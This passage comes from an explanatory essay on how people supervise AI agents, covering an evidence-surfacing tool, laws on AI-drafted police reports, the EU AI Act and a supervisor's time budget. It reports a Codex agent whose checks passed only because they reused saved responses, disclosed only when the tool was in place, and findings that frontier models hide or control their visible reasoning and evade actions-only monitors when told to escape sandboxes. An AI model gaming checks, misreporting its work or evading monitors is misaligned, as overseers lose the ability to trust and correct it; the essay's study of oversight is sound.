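A score of 0.61 in the last column means that the model found at least one key piece of evidence in 61 per cent of sessions. In the other 39 per cent, it would have pointed the supervisor to something else or to nothing. Organising the evidence helped with long records as well as short ones. This matters because the models did worse on long records, which people are least likely to read. Stronger models will probably score higher.

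Sun and colleagues also connected the system to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent's checks of an online service had passed only because they reused saved responses. Codex had never contacted the live service, but it disclosed this only when the system was in place. The researchers had adapted all five tasks from known problems, so the results illustrate the system more than they test how often it works.

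Nobody measured whether people supervised better with this help. A supervisor who gets good warnings may stop looking for problems the warnings miss, which would be a form of automation bias. She also learns about the work in fragments. A warning that the agent dropped some records is useful only if she knows enough about the data to judge whether dropping them was reasonable.

Designs that have the supervisor read a model's reasoning are becoming less reliable. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. A supervisor who reads the reasoning to find out why an agent chose one method over another may therefore learn less from it, and has less reason to trust it.

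The log of actions is still available, and Sun's system uses it together with the agent's messages to the user. But the institute also found that when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models had. Checking the result directly or doing a task by hand does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

### What the law requires

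California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly by AI to name the program and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the AI and which video and audio it drew on.

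Until recently, Draft One could not have met the rule about first drafts. An Axon manager said the company deliberately did not store them, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Axon has since added an option to keep the draft from before the officer's edits, but it is off by default, so a Californian agency has to turn it on. Where no law requires disclosure, agencies choose whether to disclose the use of AI. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers an investigation that found some agencies had turned off the tools that show which reports AI wrote.

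California's law could make the missing research possible, though it does not require officers to write anything themselves and does not directly help their memory. Researchers could use the first draft, the final report and the video to list the draft's errors and count how many the officer corrected. They could also compare officers who narrated the incident first with those who did not, though a fair comparison would need random assignment.

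The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for recruitment and some police work, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The Act does not specify who should write the reports.

It also requires that people can oversee the system, which Mitchell and colleagues summarise as being able to spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to automation bias. Organisations must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. None of these requirements obliges anyone to show, with planted errors or otherwise, that the overseers catch mistakes.

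The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed high-risk purpose and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Most coding agents fall outside these rules unless someone uses them for a high-risk purpose.

### A time budget for 40 tasks a day

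Whether a supervisor has time to write anything depends on how much work her agents do. Suppose she supervises 40 agent tasks a day and, for one in ten, writes her own account before reading the agent's report. The times below are invented, though six minutes is close to what people needed to judge a finished answer in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| | Tasks | Minutes each | Total minutes |
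|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's report and check the result | 36 | 6 | 216 |
| Inspect the work (10), write an account (5), then read the report and check the result (6) | 4 | 21 | 84 |
| All tasks | 40 | | 300 |

The personal accounts add an hour a day to the 240 minutes she would need without them. They have to be short, because four reports like those that took Manchester's officers 55 minutes each would add up to more than three and a half hours.

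Writing the accounts does not, by itself, help the supervisor catch many extra errors. Suppose 5 per cent of the tasks, or two a day, contain a silent defect, and she normally catches 40 per cent of these, about the same as the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. If inspecting and describing the work raises her detection rate to 60 per cent on the four chosen tasks, she will catch one extra defect every 25 working days, for 25 hours of work.

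Most of the benefit would have to come from the other 36 tasks. If writing four accounts a day keeps her well enough informed to catch 45 per cent of the defects in those tasks instead of 40, she will catch one more defect about every 11 days. But if she cannot find the extra hour, she will have to cut her time on each of those tasks from six minutes to about four minutes and 20 seconds. If hurrying lowers her detection rate on them by just over two percentage points, the loss will cancel the direct gain from the accounts.

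She should choose the four tasks at random, after the agents have finished, because otherwise she will tend to pick the ones she already understands. If the 40 tasks come from eight projects of equal size, each project has a 43 per cent chance of getting an account on a given day and a 94 per cent chance over a five-day week. She would then seldom go more than a week or two without looking closely at a given project. She could also reserve one or two of the four for decisions that a monitor has flagged, but she would then look at projects with fewer flags less often.

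An employer could use planted errors to test whether the accounts improve detection on the other tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of picking up a rise in the detection rate from 40 to 45 per cent, it would need about 1,500 planted errors with the accounts and 1,500 without. One supervisor who was given two a day would need nearly six years. Thirty supervisors could finish in ten weeks, working five weeks with the accounts and five without, or somewhat longer if their detection rates varied widely.
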